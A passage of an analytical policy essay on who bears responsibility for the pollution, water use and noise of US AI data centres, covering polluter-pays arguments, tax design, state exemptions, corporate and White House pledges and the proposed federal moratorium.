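In 1920 the economist Arthur Pigou set out the reason for charging polluters. If a firm's costs leave out the harm it does, the firm will do too much of whatever causes the harm, and a tax equal to the harm corrects this. Suppose the example campus is in Virginia, and better cooling would cut its electricity use by 5% at a cost of $6 million a year. At $95 per MWh the owner would save only $4.2 million on its bill, so it wouldn't buy the equipment. But the cut would also prevent about $4 million of damage, for a total benefit of $8.2 million. A tax of $92 per MWh, in line with Muller's estimate of the damage, would make the equipment worth buying for the owner.

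The moral reason is that people who harm others should compensate them. It often supports the same charge as Pigou's argument, but not always. Pigou's tax changes the owner's decision even if the state spends the money on roads and the households downwind of the power plant get nothing. On the moral view, those households have a claim to the money. They may also have a claim for damage that a firm did ten years ago, although paying now can't change what the firm did then.

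Grossman reports that scholars still disagree about the reason behind the polluter-pays principle, and that some see it only as a ban on subsidies. In 1973 the OECD's environment committee called it "no more than an efficiency principle", but the public argument about data centres is mostly about fairness.

### The argument step by step

Applied to data centres, the argument runs:

1. Running a data centre harms other people.
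2. The firm that runs it controls the activity that does the harm.
3. The firm profits from the activity.
4. Nothing excuses the firm from paying.
5. The firm should therefore pay for the harm.

The evidence of harm is good, though other companies emit most of the pollution. A firm might reply that a rival would have built a similar data centre anyway, so its data centre made no difference. That could well be true during a boom. But the rival could say the same about the firm, and then nobody would be responsible for the pollution. A tax on every data centre avoids this problem because the amount doesn't depend on what a rival would have done.

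The firm decides how much electricity to use and where, although it doesn't run the power plants. By Muller's figures, building the example campus in Oregon instead of Iowa would prevent more than half of the damage. The firm has much less control over later events, such as a utility's decision to keep an old coal plant open.

The polluter-pays argument does not depend on whether the polluter makes a profit. A charity whose generator made its neighbours ill would owe them as much as a company would, and an AI developer that loses money does as much damage per MWh as a profitable one. Profit is relevant to a different rule, under which everyone who benefits from an activity shares its costs.

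The possible excuses need more discussion, and so does the word "firm", because several firms usually have a hand in one data centre.

### Which firm is the polluter

When somebody asks a chatbot a question, an AI developer's model may answer it on servers that belong to a cloud company, in a landlord's building, with electricity from somebody else's gas plant. Each of them can reduce the pollution in a different way:

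| Who | What they can change |
|---|---|
| Power plant owner | Fuel, filters, running hours |
| Data centre landlord | Site, cooling, backup generators, noise |
| Cloud company | Choice of building and servers, how fully it uses them |
| AI developer | Size of its models, when and where it trains them |
| User | How much to ask for |

In the 1970s the OECD thought it fairly obvious that the polluter was the party in control of the activity that releases the pollution. For smoke from a gas plant, that is the plant's owner, and for diesel exhaust, the data centre's operator. In 1975 the European Commission chose a wider definition, which includes anyone who "creates conditions leading to such damage". That covers the cloud company and the AI developer and, taken literally, the user and perhaps the legislature that invited the data centre. To choose among so many polluters, the Commission said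 the cost should fall at the point in the chain where a charge is easy to administer and does most for the environment.

This seems a sensible way to decide who should be legally liable for a charge. The power plant's owner is the best one to charge if the plant's own government is willing to act, because the owner can fit a filter and a data centre cannot. All the plant's customers then pay through the price of electricity. But Virginia cannot tax a coal plant in West Virginia, though it can tax the electricity that a data centre in Virginia uses. Users are the worst ones to charge, because the government would have to collect tiny sums from millions of people who don't know which power plant served them.

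A colocation site, where a landlord houses tenants' servers, is the hardest case. Suppose a landlord's building in Virginia draws 26 MW on average, with 20 MW for the tenants' servers and 6 MW for cooling and other losses. Generating that electricity does about $21 million of damage a year, $16 million for the servers and $5 million for cooling and other losses. One tenant is a cloud company whose servers draw 5 MW, and it rents them all to an AI developer. The landlord could reduce the damage by buying better chillers and the developer could reduce it by training smaller models, but neither controls the other's decision.

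If each party paid for what it controls, the landlord would owe $5 million and the tenants $16 million, and the cloud company and the developer would have to divide $4 million between them. Even this split is rough, because servers that use less power also need less cooling. A charge on the landlord's electricity meter is much simpler, but its effect depends on the leases. If tenants pay for power by the MWh, they pay the charge in proportion to their use, and the landlord's main reason to improve the cooling is to attract tenants with lower bills. If tenants pay a flat rent, the landlord bears the whole charge until the leases end, and the tenants have no new reason to save power. A legislature could give them one by making landlords bill each tenant for its metered share.

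### What the emission scopes settle

Companies report their greenhouse gas emissions in three categories, called scopes, set by a private accounting standard, the Greenhouse Gas Protocol. Scope 1 is what a company's own equipment emits, such as its diesel generators. Scope 2 is what power plants emit to produce the electricity it buys. Scope 3 is all other emissions along its value chain, such as those from making its chips and running the servers it rents from other firms.

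Suppose one AI developer rents the whole example campus, whose electricity causes 307,000 tonnes of carbon dioxide emissions a year. The power plants' owners report those tonnes under scope 1, the campus owner under scope 2 and the developer under scope 3. Their reports add up to 921,000 tonnes, three times what enters the atmosphere. This double counting is deliberate, because all three can help to reduce the same emissions. But a government that charged every firm for all its scopes would charge for each of these tonnes three times.

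The scopes determine which tonnes each company should report, at least in simple cases. In a colocation building, landlords and tenants can disagree over who counts the servers' electricity under scope 2 and who counts it under scope 3, depending on how they define control. The scopes also do not determine what share of the damage each company should pay for, and they do not cover fine particles, water or noise.

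### Objections and replies

A company can point out that it complies with every permit. That is a complete answer under the 1972 rule, which only requires polluters to pay for the measures that the authorities demand. It doesn't answer the broad version, since pollution below the legal limit still harms people. Compliance protects a firm from punishment, and perhaps from blame, but a builder with a valid permit who cracks a neighbour's wall can still reasonably be expected to pay for the wall. The OECD likewise rejects the idea that paying entitles a polluter to pollute. A firm that built under one set of rules can fairly complain if the government later charges it for past years, but it has much less reason to complain about a charge on next year's electricity.

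Another objection is that power plants already pay for their emissions. New York and several other northeastern states do require them to buy an allowance for each ton of carbon dioxide. If a gas plant emits 0.4 tonnes per MWh and pays $20 a tonne, the price of its electricity includes $8 per MWh for carbon. At $190 a tonne, the damage is $76 per MWh, so $68 remains unpaid. Charging the data centre the full $76 would count the $8 twice, which Faivre and Cen warn against. In most states, plants pay nothing for carbon, so the whole $76 remains unpaid. The objection is much stronger if the government fixes the total number of allowances. A new data centre then raises the price of allowances but not total emissions, unless it draws power from plants outside the scheme.

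Firms may also pass a charge on to their customers. Faivre and Cen reply that this is often how a corrective tax works, because higher prices lead customers to buy less of what causes the harm. Prices need not rise sharply. The owner of the example campus spends $600 million a year on equipment and about $83 million on electricity, so a charge for $81 million of damage would raise its costs by less than 12%. It is hard to see why customers should be spared this increase at the expense of people who breathe the smoke and don't get the computing. Much of the burden could fall on small firms and poorer users, but the government could use some of the revenue to help them.

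Granting a data centre a tax break is not the same as consenting to its pollution, because an agreement like Virginia's deals with investment, jobs and wages. A legislature also can't consent on behalf of a household in another state. If a state waives $180 million to attract a campus, it is badly placed to treat the firm as a wrongdoer for harm the state knew about when it invited the firm, but the people who suffer that harm made no such bargain.

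The economist Ronald Coase raised a more basic difficulty in *The Problem of Social Cost* (1960), arguing that harm always has two sides. A data centre's fans disturb nobody unless somebody lives nearby, and a rule that protects the neighbours imposes a cost on the firm. Coase therefore asked which solution costs least overall. Suppose the noise does $5 million of harm to 300 households, quieter fans would cost $3 million, and soundproofing the houses would solve the problem for $1 million. The houses get soundproofed whichever side has the legal right. The firm pays if the residents have a right to quiet, and the residents pay if the firm has a right to make noise. The OECD accepts that payments from victims to a polluter are sometimes the most efficient solution.

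Coase knew that this result depends on bargaining being easy. Even 300 households may fail to agree, because each would like the others to pay, and the millions of people who breathe fine particles cannot negotiate. The law then has to decide who bears the cost. Firms are usually the better choice, because they can reduce pollution, while a household can't filter the outdoor air. However, Coase's argument weakens the moral claim of someone who knowingly buys a cheap house next to a working data centre, because the low price has already compensated the buyer.

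### Taxes, limits and liability

A government can make a firm pay by taxing its pollution, limiting its emissions or requiring it to compensate victims. With a tax of $20,000 per tonne, the owner of the campus with gas turbines would owe $5.8 million a year if it did nothing. The controls would cost $2 million and cut the tax bill by $5.2 million, so the owner would install them and pay $0.6 million for the remaining 29 tonnes. A limit of 29 tonnes a year would reduce emissions by the same amount, but the owner would pay nothing for what it still emits.

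The results differ if the controls cost $6 million. An owner who faces the tax would rather pay $5.8 million and keep polluting. A limit would force the owner to spend the $6 million, which is more than the harm the controls prevent. The tax is better here, but only if $20,000 is the right figure for the harm each tonne does. If the turbines are beside a school and each tonne does $40,000 of harm, the controls would prevent $10.4 million of damage, but the tax would not be high enough to make the owner install them. A limit is therefore safer for turbines near homes. Carbon dioxide does the same harm wherever it comes from, so a tax has an advantage there because firms make the cheapest cuts first.

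Liability laws make a firm compensate people after it has harmed them. Principle 13 of the Rio Declaration calls on governments to develop such laws for victims of pollution. Liability suits noise, because residents can record the sound and identify the building it comes from. It hardly works for fine particles, because a family can't show that pollution from power plants caused a particular death, let alone pollution from generating the electricity that one data centre used.

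### What to tax and whom

Faivre and Cen separate four things that arguments about taxing AI often run together. The tax base is the thing that the government taxes. The taxpayer is whoever legally owes the tax, and the remitter is whoever sends in the money. Incidence describes who ends up poorer once prices have adjusted. They discuss three possible bases for a tax aimed at data centres:

- **Tokens**, the fragments of words that an AI model reads and writes. The user would owe the tax and the model's provider could collect it. But it would largely miss training, so the example campus could spend a year training a model, use 876,000 MWh and owe nothing.
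- **Purchases of computing.** This base includes rented computing for training, but a hyperscale company that runs its own servers doesn't buy computing from anyone. The tax would fall on its smaller competitors, unless the government also taxed internal use by the hour.
- **Electricity and water.** Utilities already meter both, and the operator would owe the tax whatever the servers were doing.

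The paper doesn't choose among them. Taxing electricity seems clearly the best option for pollution, because it is closest to the harm and nobody has to decide which computing counts as AI. A fourth possibility in the paper, taxing the capacity a data centre reserves, would encourage steadier demand and might help with grid planning, but would do less to reduce the fuel burned.

The rate is harder to get right. Muller's figures imply damage of about $66 per MWh in Oregon and $152 in Iowa, so a single rate of $92 would charge too much in Oregon and too little in Iowa. A single rate for water would have the same problem. The government could set a different rate for each grid or river basin, but this would make the law more complicated.

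A tax in one state may also push data centres into another, possibly one with dirtier power. A federal tax would prevent this within the United States. Faivre and Cen note that Congress can pass tax laws with a simple majority through budget reconciliation, while most other regulation can need a larger majority in the Senate. They also expect AI companies to lobby for exemptions, and point out that the revenue may never reach the people harmed unless the law sets it aside for them.

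### What companies have promised

In January 2026, Microsoft accepted much of the argument as it applies to electricity. Its *Building Community-First AI Infrastructure* (2026) calls it "both unfair and politically unrealistic" to ask the public to help pay for AI's electricity when technology companies are so profitable. The company promises to ask utilities and regulators for rates high enough to cover the cost of serving its data centres, and to keep paying for the transmission lines and substations they need. It also promises to replenish more water than it withdraws, in the same water districts, and not to ask municipalities for lower property tax.

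At Loudoun's rate, Microsoft's property tax promise could be worth about $37 million a year to a county hosting the example campus. But Microsoft makes no promise about state sales tax exemptions, which save the campus almost the same amount, so it could keep its word and still buy every server without paying sales tax.

Microsoft aims to improve its "water-use intensity" by 40% by 2030. Intensity is water used per unit of activity, so if activity doubles, total water use still rises by 20%. The promise to replenish water is stronger, although a wetland that stores more water in spring may not help a town's utility on the hottest day of August. The plan covers data centres that Microsoft will "build, own, and operate", which appears to exclude space it rents. It sets no target for emissions. Microsoft has a separate goal of removing more carbon than it emits by 2030, but it can pursue that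 goal without reducing pollution from the power plant that supplies a particular site.

Microsoft wanted to put its January plan into practice in the first half of 2026, and its *Building AI infrastructure the Community-First way in Canada* (2026) extended the approach to Canada in April. The achievements listed in the January plan are mostly older projects or work already under way. They include a plant that recycles cooling water in Quincy, Washington, more than $25 million for water and sewer works in Leesburg, Virginia, and contracts for 7.9 GW of new generation on the Midwestern grid. These projects show that Microsoft was already willing to pay some of these costs, but we can't tell from them whether the new promises changed anything.

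Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI, Oracle and xAI signed a broader promise on 4 March, according to EPA (2026). Under the White House's *Ratepayer Protection Pledge* (2026), companies agree to "build, bring, or buy" the new power they need and to pay for grid upgrades. They also agree to pay for the power and lines that utilities provide for them, even if they don't use the electricity. The other two promises are to hire and train local people and to make backup generators available when the grid is short of power.

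| Cost | Microsoft's plan | White House pledge |
|---|---|---|
| New power supply | Pay rates that cover the cost | Build, bring or buy it |
| Grid upgrades | Pay | Pay |
| Reserved power that goes unused | Contract in advance | Pay |
| Water | Use less, replenish more than it withdraws | No promise |
| Local property tax | Ask for no reduction | No promise |
| State sales tax | No promise | No promise |
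| Carbon and air pollution | No target | No promise |
| Noise | No promise | No promise |

The White House pledge could increase pollution if companies meet it by installing gas turbines on site or running their backup diesel engines for more hours.

The pledge also doesn't specify how a developer, a cloud company and a landlord should divide the cost of a shared building. Each signatory promises to pay for "their data centers", but OpenAI rents much of its computing from other companies, including Microsoft and Oracle, which also signed. In July the White House expanded the pledge to utilities, developers and states. Boak and Daly (2026), in *Trump expands a voluntary pledge to protect consumers from high utility bills*, reported that 23 governors and at least 187 companies had signed, including the large colocation landlords Equinix and Digital Realty.

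The EPA announced that the pledge would now cover 80% of the power delivered to American homes and businesses. The figure reflects the signatories' size and doesn't mean that 80% of customers are protected from higher bills. The governors of Maryland and Pennsylvania, two states on the PJM grid, did not sign. NOTUS's *Trump Expands His Ratepayer Pledge With Republican Governors, Utilities* reports that, according to their spokespeople, nobody had invited them.

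The pledge is nonbinding, and its text contains no deadlines, penalties or reporting requirements, so a household whose bill rises has no claim against the companies. In July, Boak and Daly wrote that it was unclear whether consumers would see real savings. PJM's market monitor was also sceptical.

A promise becomes enforceable when a company agrees on a rate with its utility and the state regulator approves that rate. Patel (2026), in *White House Expands Data Center Ratepayer Pledge*, found concern about cost shifting in both parties, and the House of Representatives passed a bill to limit it on 16 September. Analysts quoted by Howland (2026), in *House passes ratepayer protection bill to limit data center cost shifts*, did not expect the Senate to pass the bill before the November elections, and thought it would "largely reinforce" what states were already doing. AEP Ohio's tariff, for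 example, already binds large new data centres, whether or not their owners have signed a pledge.

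## The argument that governments are responsible

A household near a new data centre may blame the state that waived $180 million of tax to attract it, as well as the firm that runs it. The case against the government depends on four claims:

1. The incentive brought the data centre.
2. The government could foresee the harm.
3. The government had the power to prevent it.
4. The government was acting for other people, and those people bear the harm.

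Calling a government responsible can mean that it should pay for the damage or that it should have decided differently. Governments pay with taxes, so if a state compensated everyone its data centres harmed, many of those people would be paying part of their own compensation. The argument therefore supports changing policy better than it supports claiming damages.

### How much of the damage an incentive brings

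Generating electricity for the example campus releases about 307,000 tonnes of carbon dioxide a year. If the but-for share is 30%, as in Georgia, the incentive brings about 92,000 of those tonnes to the state. A single campus either came because of the incentive or didn't, so the 92,000 tonnes is an average across campuses. In a state with ten such campuses, three would have come because of the incentive, and they would account for 921,000 of the 3.07 million tonnes released each year.

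The effect on the climate depends on what would have happened to those three campuses otherwise. If firms would have built them in another state, the emissions there have to come off the total:

change in emissions = 30% × 876,000 MWh × (emission factor here − emission factor there)

| Without the incentive, the campus would | Change in total emissions (tonnes a year) |
|---|---|
| Use a grid at 0.45 tonnes per MWh | −26,000 |
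| Use a grid at 0.35, the same as here | 0 |
| Use a grid at 0.25 | +26,000 |
| Not exist | +92,000 |

*Average per campus, with a but-for share of 30%.*

At $190 a tonne, the 26,000 tonnes amount to a benefit of about $5 million a year in the top row and damage of the same amount in the third. The actual effect is probably a mixture of the rows, because exemptions change where some campuses are built and lead firms to build a few extra ones. If the other grid's emissions intensity is 0.45, the incentive still raises total emissions when more than 22% of the campuses it attracts would not otherwise exist anywhere.

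A state with a legal limit on its own emissions needs the 92,000-tonne figure, while judging whether the incentive harmed the climate requires the table. Both must use the but-for share that the government uses for jobs. For example, JLARC's 2019 study of Virginia's exemption used 90% to calculate jobs. On that assumption, the exemption also brings 276,000 of the campus's 307,000 tonnes of emissions.

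The state may also deserve some blame for helping to pay for the 70% of data centres that would have come anyway. Someone who hands a burglar a ladder does wrong even if the burglar already had one. Data centres, unlike burglaries, are lawful and useful, but the comparison shows that it is possible to contribute to a harm without changing how much of it occurs. Such a contribution is a reason to criticise how the state spent its money, but the difference the incentive made to the harm is the better measure of how much damage to attribute to it.

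### Do firms choose cleaner grids?

Incentives would usually reduce emissions if they drew firms to clean grids from dirty ones they would otherwise choose, but researchers have not found this pattern. *CATS* (2026), a study of how to schedule computing to cut emissions, found that recent growth in the United States had not brought data centres closer to low-carbon power. Two of the largest new AI sites, Stargate in Abilene, Texas, and xAI's in Memphis, Tennessee, are on grids that emit about 0.50 and 0.53 tonnes of carbon dioxide per MWh. At Abilene's rate, the example campus would emit about 130,000 tonnes a year more than at 0.35 tonnes per MWh. Firms in Europe put over half of their new data centres on low-carbon grids.

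*Moving bits instead of watts* (2026) models what happens when firms move data-centre capacity between countries. Moving it from the United States to Canada cuts emissions by 54.4 million tonnes a year, while moving it from Europe to North Africa adds 16.8 million. Emissions rise when firms choose locations for their land, water or network connections and give little weight to carbon. A tax exemption granted without regard to carbon could have the same effect.

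Xiao, Fuso Nerini and colleagues (2025), in *Environmental impact and net-zero pathways for sustainable artificial intelligence servers*, estimate that new AI servers in the United States could add 24 to 44 million tonnes of emissions a year by 2030. The best practices could cut these emissions by up to 73% and water use by up to 86%. The researchers' laboratory, PEESE, attributes these reductions to better siting, cleaner grids and more efficient operation together, so siting alone would achieve less.

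Xiao and colleagues also recommend that AI companies use the Midwest's clean-energy potential, meaning the wind and solar farms that developers could build there. Muller measures the power plants that run today, and by those averages Iowa and Ohio are the two most damaging of the six states compared earlier. An exemption that draws a campus to Iowa therefore adds a lot of pollution unless new clean power comes with it.

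### Why local harm does not cancel

Carbon emissions in one state can cancel savings in another because both affect the same people, but fine particles harm different people depending on where they are emitted. If an incentive moves the example campus from Iowa to Georgia, Muller's averages imply that yearly air pollution damage falls from $36 million to $12 million. The country is $24 million a year better off, but people downwind of the power plants that supply Georgia suffer $12 million of harm a year that they would otherwise have escaped. With a but-for share of 30%, the incentive is responsible for an average of $3.6 million a year of that harm per campus, wherever the campus would otherwise have gone.

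Saving water in a wet river basin does not relieve shortages in a dry one. *The Hidden Water Geography of U.S. Hyperscale Data Centers* (Guidi and Dominici, 2026) maps water consumption for 472 sites and estimates the total at about 300 billion litres a year, three quarters of it at power plants. Cooling puts the most pressure on water-stressed basins in the West and the south-central states. Power plants' water consumption is concentrated elsewhere. Three of 24 grid areas, in the East and supplied mostly by fossil fuels, account for 59% of it. Moving a data centre can therefore reduce demand for cooling water in one basin but increase power plants' demand on a river hundreds of miles from either site.

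A state can thus say truthfully that its exemption lowered the world's emissions while the exemption made some of its own residents worse off.

### What governments could foresee

Legislatures learn about the effects of an exemption mainly from official evaluations, and the rules for these evaluations largely leave out the environment. Georgia's law requires a history of the exemption, an estimate of forgone revenue, the state's administrative costs, the economic impact and the return on investment. Minnesota's has nine components, including a comparison with direct spending and an analysis of who ultimately benefits, but none is environmental as Justice and Shepherd describe them.

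Both evaluations discuss strain on power grids and water systems but leave it out of the calculated return. The Minnesota study credits the exemption with $21.4 million of value added in 2024, including $9 million from generating electricity for the data centres, but subtracts nothing for the emissions from generating that electricity.

Justice and Shepherd project that new data centres will raise Georgia's electricity demand by 49% by 2030, and note that most of the new supply in the near term is likely to burn fossil fuels. Georgia Power, the state's largest utility, expects to need up to 10,000 MW of new capacity, about 80% of it (8,000 MW) for data centres. Muller assumes that data centres draw 55% of their capacity on average. If the exemption brings 30% of the 8,000 MW, those data centres would use about 11.6 million MWh a year at that rate. At Muller's average damage per MWh for Georgia,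 they would do about $1.2 billion of damage a year. This would offset a large part of the $2.9 billion of value added that Justice and Shepherd expect from the exemption in 2030, though the damage could be lower because new gas plants may be somewhat cleaner than the average.

Most of the $1.2 billion is climate damage. Air pollution, whose harm is more local, accounts for only about $160 million, so an evaluation that counted just that harm would reach much the same conclusion as the present one.

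Courts in negligence cases usually ask whether a defendant could foresee the kind of harm, not its size. Anyone could foresee in 2018 that data centres would need a lot of power. Governments can fairly say that the AI boom surprised them. Ohio's officials underestimated the revenue loss by a factor of almost twelve, and they would probably have underestimated the pollution by a similar margin. But a state that leaves environmental costs out of its evaluation rules is partly to blame for not knowing them.

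A legislature has less excuse each time it renews an exemption. JLARC reported on noise, diesel generators, water and future power bills in late 2024. Virginia's 2025 budget legislation then extended the exemption from 2035 to 2050, according to Justice and Shepherd.

### Who could have prevented the harm

Several governments have power over a US data centre, and each can point to another:

| Decision | Who makes it | What it cannot control |
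|---|---|---|
| Air permits | State agencies, under federal standards | Power plants in other states |
| Water | State agencies for large withdrawals, local utilities for supply | Water use at distant power plants |
| Zoning and noise | County or city | The source of the electricity |
| Electricity rates | State regulator for retail, FERC for wholesale | Pollution that the law permits |
| Sales tax exemption | State legislature | Projects that would come anyway |

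A county may say that the state attracted the data centre with a tax exemption, and the state may say that the county chose the site. Both can be right. If a campus needs both the exemption and a rezoning, either government could have stopped it, and one government's failure to do so doesn't excuse the other. The county is usually more to blame for noise, because no campus can be built near homes without its permission, whereas only 30% of campuses depend on the state's exemption.

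Counties also have their own reasons to accept data centres. Justice and Shepherd combined four large projects around Atlanta into one representative data centre, worth $2.28 billion. Its local governments waived 17% of the property tax and still collected $27.8 million a year.

A state has much less control over the pollution from the electricity it uses. Virginia cannot order a coal plant in West Virginia to fit a filter. The federal Clean Air Act requires each state to prevent emissions that contribute significantly to violations of air standards downwind, but for that plant the duty falls on West Virginia, even if the customers are in Virginia. Only the federal government can regulate in both states, so it is partly responsible for the pollution even though it does not grant the state tax exemptions.

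Congress has less direct control over retail electricity rates. The House bill of September would make state regulators consider whether data centres should bear the cost of their electricity, according to News From The States' *Trump likes data centers. Congress seems stuck* (2026), but the states would still decide.

A legislature can refuse to grant the exemption whatever other governments do. For data centres that would not otherwise come to its jurisdiction, refusing is enough to prevent the environmental harm they would cause there.

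### Whom a government acts for

Firms answer mainly to their owners, while a legislature acts for its residents, much as a trustee manages money for a family. If a trustee invests in a factory that poisons the family's well, a good return doesn't by itself justify the investment, because the trustee was supposed to look after the family and not only its money. A state's duty to its residents is therefore stricter in one respect than a firm's, because the state can't use the firm's defence that it was pursuing its own lawful interests.

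But many of the people harmed live elsewhere, and the trustee argument gives a household in West Virginia or Bangladesh no claim on Virginia's legislature. Their claim has to rest on the ordinary duty not to harm others, which also applies to governments. In international law, the Rio Declaration makes countries responsible for ensuring that activities under their control don't damage the environment of other countries. A state that attracts a polluting project for its own revenue therefore fails in its duty as trustee to its residents and in its duty not to harm outsiders, though its residents at least get something in return.

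### Secrecy agreements

Local officials often sign nondisclosure agreements before a developer will discuss a project. These may cover the company's name, the size of the site and its expected power and water use. Newsweek's *Who are Josh Hawley's allies in national data center moratorium?* (2026) reports that residents have objected to local leaders' lack of openness about data-centre deals.

Developers have a reasonable case for some secrecy until they have bought the land or secured an option on it, because farmers who learn that a trillion-dollar company needs all their fields can each hold out for a higher price. Developers have normally secured the land before the county votes on the rezoning, so this reason no longer applies by then. Nor does it justify hiding how much water a data centre uses after it opens.

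The city of The Dalles in Oregon went to court in 2021 to stop a newspaper from obtaining the water records of Google's data centres, which the city treated as a trade secret. It dropped the case in 2022. The records showed that Google used about 355 million gallons in 2021, more than a quarter of the city's water and about four times what the example campus would consume on site.

Secrecy about a developer's plans strengthens the case against a government. Officials who have seen the plans can't say that they didn't know, or that residents agreed to something they were never shown. Secrecy also prevents other people from finding mistakes. For example, a hydrologist who lives in the county can't warn the council about an aquifer if the council has kept the project secret.

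### Exemptions from environmental review

The National Environmental Policy Act requires US federal agencies to study the environmental effects of their major decisions. A data centre on private land usually needs no such study unless it requires a federal permit or federal money, and a state tax exemption doesn't trigger one. In July 2025 President Trump ordered agencies to presume that federal money covering less than half of a data-centre project's cost doesn't trigger a review. Some states have their own review laws, but a statutory tax exemption rarely requires anyone to study the projects it will attract.

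Congress has now voted to narrow federal reviews further. On 1 December 2026 the House passed the Bipartisan American Affordability and Jobs Act by 249 votes to 176 and sent it to Trump, who had promised to sign it. According to *Congress approves milestone legislation to super charge data center growth* (Blum, 2026), the bill speeds up permits for power lines, solar farms and gas pipelines, narrows environmental reviews and limits litigation. House Democratic leaders said that it "guts the National Environmental Policy Act" (CBS News, *House passes permitting reform bill that divided Democrats, sending it to Trump*). Renewable-energy companies supported it because wind and solar farms need new transmission lines, which are hard to get approved.

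The law could therefore reduce pollution or increase it, depending on what developers build. *What BAAJA bill means for data centers* (Edwards, 2026) reports that utilities would have to state separately how much electricity they sell to data centres. Legislators should then have better figures for data centres' total consumption but know less about the effects of individual projects.

The act is stricter with the firms on costs, because it directs federal regulators to make large data centres pay for their electricity and the grid upgrades they need. The office of Senator Martin Heinrich, one of the bill's sponsors, expects the data centres to contribute about $55 billion to transmission over ten years, $35 billion more than under current policy. Those payments would not cover damage to health.

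### Is the exemption an environmentally harmful subsidy?

The OECD calls a subsidy environmentally harmful if it leads to more environmental damage than there would be without it, whatever the government intended. To identify such subsidies, the OECD also considers whether other rules limit the damage and whether cleaner alternatives would take over if the subsidy ended. For example, a subsidy for coal power adds no emissions if a fixed emissions cap already covers every power plant.

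A general exemption for equipment does not fit this definition well. Even where a size limit makes the exemption a subsidy, the state is lowering the price of servers rather than the price of polluting. The damage then depends on how much extra computing people buy and where that computing takes place.

The example campus spends $600 million a year on equipment and $83 million on electricity. Sales tax would add $36 million, so the exemption cuts these costs by 5%. If the owner passes on the saving and customers respond by buying 5% more computing, emissions rise by about 15,000 tonnes a year per campus. The response could be much larger or smaller, since nobody knows how sensitive demand for AI is to its price. Cheaper servers also encourage firms to replace old machines sooner, which reduces the electricity used per calculation but adds emissions from manufacturing.

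Other tax breaks fit the definition much better, such as Sweden's former cut in electricity tax, Virginia's exemption for diesel generators and Ohio's exemption for private gas-fired plants. A legislature could remove fossil-fuel equipment from the list of exempt goods without deciding whether servers should be taxable.

### Objections and replies

Defenders can say that voters chose growth and its costs by electing the legislators who passed the exemptions. This argument has some force where residents knew the terms. But Texas legislators adopted their exemption after hearing that it would have no significant fiscal impact, and secrecy agreements hide local projects from the people who would have to accept them. Voters in one state also cannot consent for people in another. Data centres were a major issue in the November 2026 midterms, in which Democrats won both chambers of Congress, according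 to Times Republican's *Some US House Dems urge a national moratorium* (2026). An election covers too many subjects to show what voters think of a tax exemption, but this result hardly suggests that they have accepted the costs.

Governments can also defend an exemption by arguing that a rival state would otherwise have taken the project. This can be a good reply on carbon, as the table of emissions shows. But it implies that the government is responsible for the noise and local air pollution, because without the exemption the campus would have been built elsewhere and these residents would not hear the fans. A governor who uses this defence also has to admit that the jobs would have existed anyway, in the other state.

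Environmental law mostly doesn't make firms pay for the harm they do, and Bolaños-Zuñiga and Lamadrid conclude that existing rules may miss costs that depend on place and time. A state that knows this and still subsidises more data centres adds to the harm that firms don't pay for. Economists often argue that a government should use a separate policy for each aim, so legislatures should tax business equipment sensibly and leave pollution to environmental law. That would be the better arrangement if environmental law charged firms for the harm. A state can't fix this alone when the power plants are in another state, but it can end its own subsidies.

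The national interest in AI is harder to weigh. Supporters of rapid construction believe that the country needs the computing for its economy and security. In November, Brett Guthrie, the Republican chairman of the House energy committee, was still firmly opposed to a pause, according to *Daily on Energy* (Patteson and Merino, 2026). If the supporters are right, the national interest is a reason to build in the United States, but a state's exemption mostly affects which state gets the data centre. The national interest is also a reason for the whole country to bear the cost. If AI raised national output by even the 0.5% in Muller's comparison, the gain would leave plenty of money for filters and compensation.

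### The federal moratorium bill

A national pause would stop states from blaming each other, because no state could take a project that another refused. Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez announced a bill for one, the *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act*, on 25 March 2026. It would bar firms from building or upgrading AI data centres until Congress passed laws to protect the public. Its definition of an AI data centre includes sites above 20 MW with the dense racks or liquid cooling typical of AI, so it would cover the example campus.

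Some of the required laws concern AI itself, such as federal approval of AI products before release. Others would make the government accountable for the effects of data centres. New sites would not be allowed to raise consumers' bills, worsen climate change or harm the environment. Affected communities could reject them, and no government could subsidise them. The energy secretary would publish quarterly reports on each site's water, emissions, noise and agreements with governments, which would end much of the secrecy.

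The bill doesn't define "subsidy", so it is unclear whether New York's exemption for every data centre or Oregon's lack of a sales tax would count. Its environmental standard is also extremely strict. Under a literal reading, a campus that added one tonne of emissions would fail, even if it replaced a dirtier one elsewhere. To stop firms from moving abroad, the bill would ban exports of AI hardware to countries without similar laws.

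PBS reported that Ocasio-Cortez and Sanders's bill to impose a moratorium on AI data centres was unlikely to advance in either chamber (*Ocasio-Cortez and Sanders push bill to impose AI data center moratorium*, 2026). Ocasio-Cortez introduced the House version on 24 June (Office of Rep. Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez, *Ocasio-Cortez Introduces House Version of the AI Data Center Moratorium Act*, 2026). Frank Pallone, the senior Democrat on the House energy committee, backed a national moratorium the same day (Siegel, *Pallone calls for national data center moratorium*, 2026). A week later, the committee was preparing to vote on data-centre energy legislation but was not considering a moratorium (Siegel and Portuondo, *Data center moratorium still has few takers on Capitol Hill*, 2026).

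New supporters came forward after the midterms. Josh Hawley, a Republican senator from Missouri, called for a moratorium after his party's losses, and on 17 November a group of current and newly elected House Democrats urged Congress to pass the Sanders and Ocasio-Cortez bill. Neither chamber had passed it by early December, when Congress approved the permitting act that should speed up construction. Unpassed bills lapse when the new Congress begins in January, so the sponsors will probably have to reintroduce theirs.

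## Dividing responsibility in two actual projects

A firm and a government can both be responsible for the same pollution, but somebody still has to decide how much each should pay. Two US projects are good tests of how to divide that responsibility. Louisiana created a tax exemption after Meta, the owner of Facebook, requested one for its Hyperion campus. xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, powers a data centre in Memphis, Tennessee, with gas turbines just across the border in Southaven, Mississippi. It installed many of the turbines without an air permit.

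### Blame, liability and the duty to put things right

People use "responsible" in at least three senses. Someone responsible for a harm may be to blame for it, because they helped to cause it by acting badly. They may be liable, which means they have to pay for it. Or they may have a duty to stop or repair it now.

A person or organisation can be responsible in one sense and not in another. A firm whose generator explodes because of a hidden manufacturing fault may owe its neighbours money without deserving any blame. A health department should investigate a town's bad air even if the department did nothing to cause it.

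When a second person is found to be at fault for some damage, the first is no less to blame but may have less to pay. Suppose a lorry driver speeds through a village with faulty brakes and hits a house, and an inspector had passed the brakes without looking at them. The inspector's failure does not make the driver any less to blame for speeding. But if the house costs $100,000 to repair, every dollar the inspector pays reduces the driver's share by a dollar.

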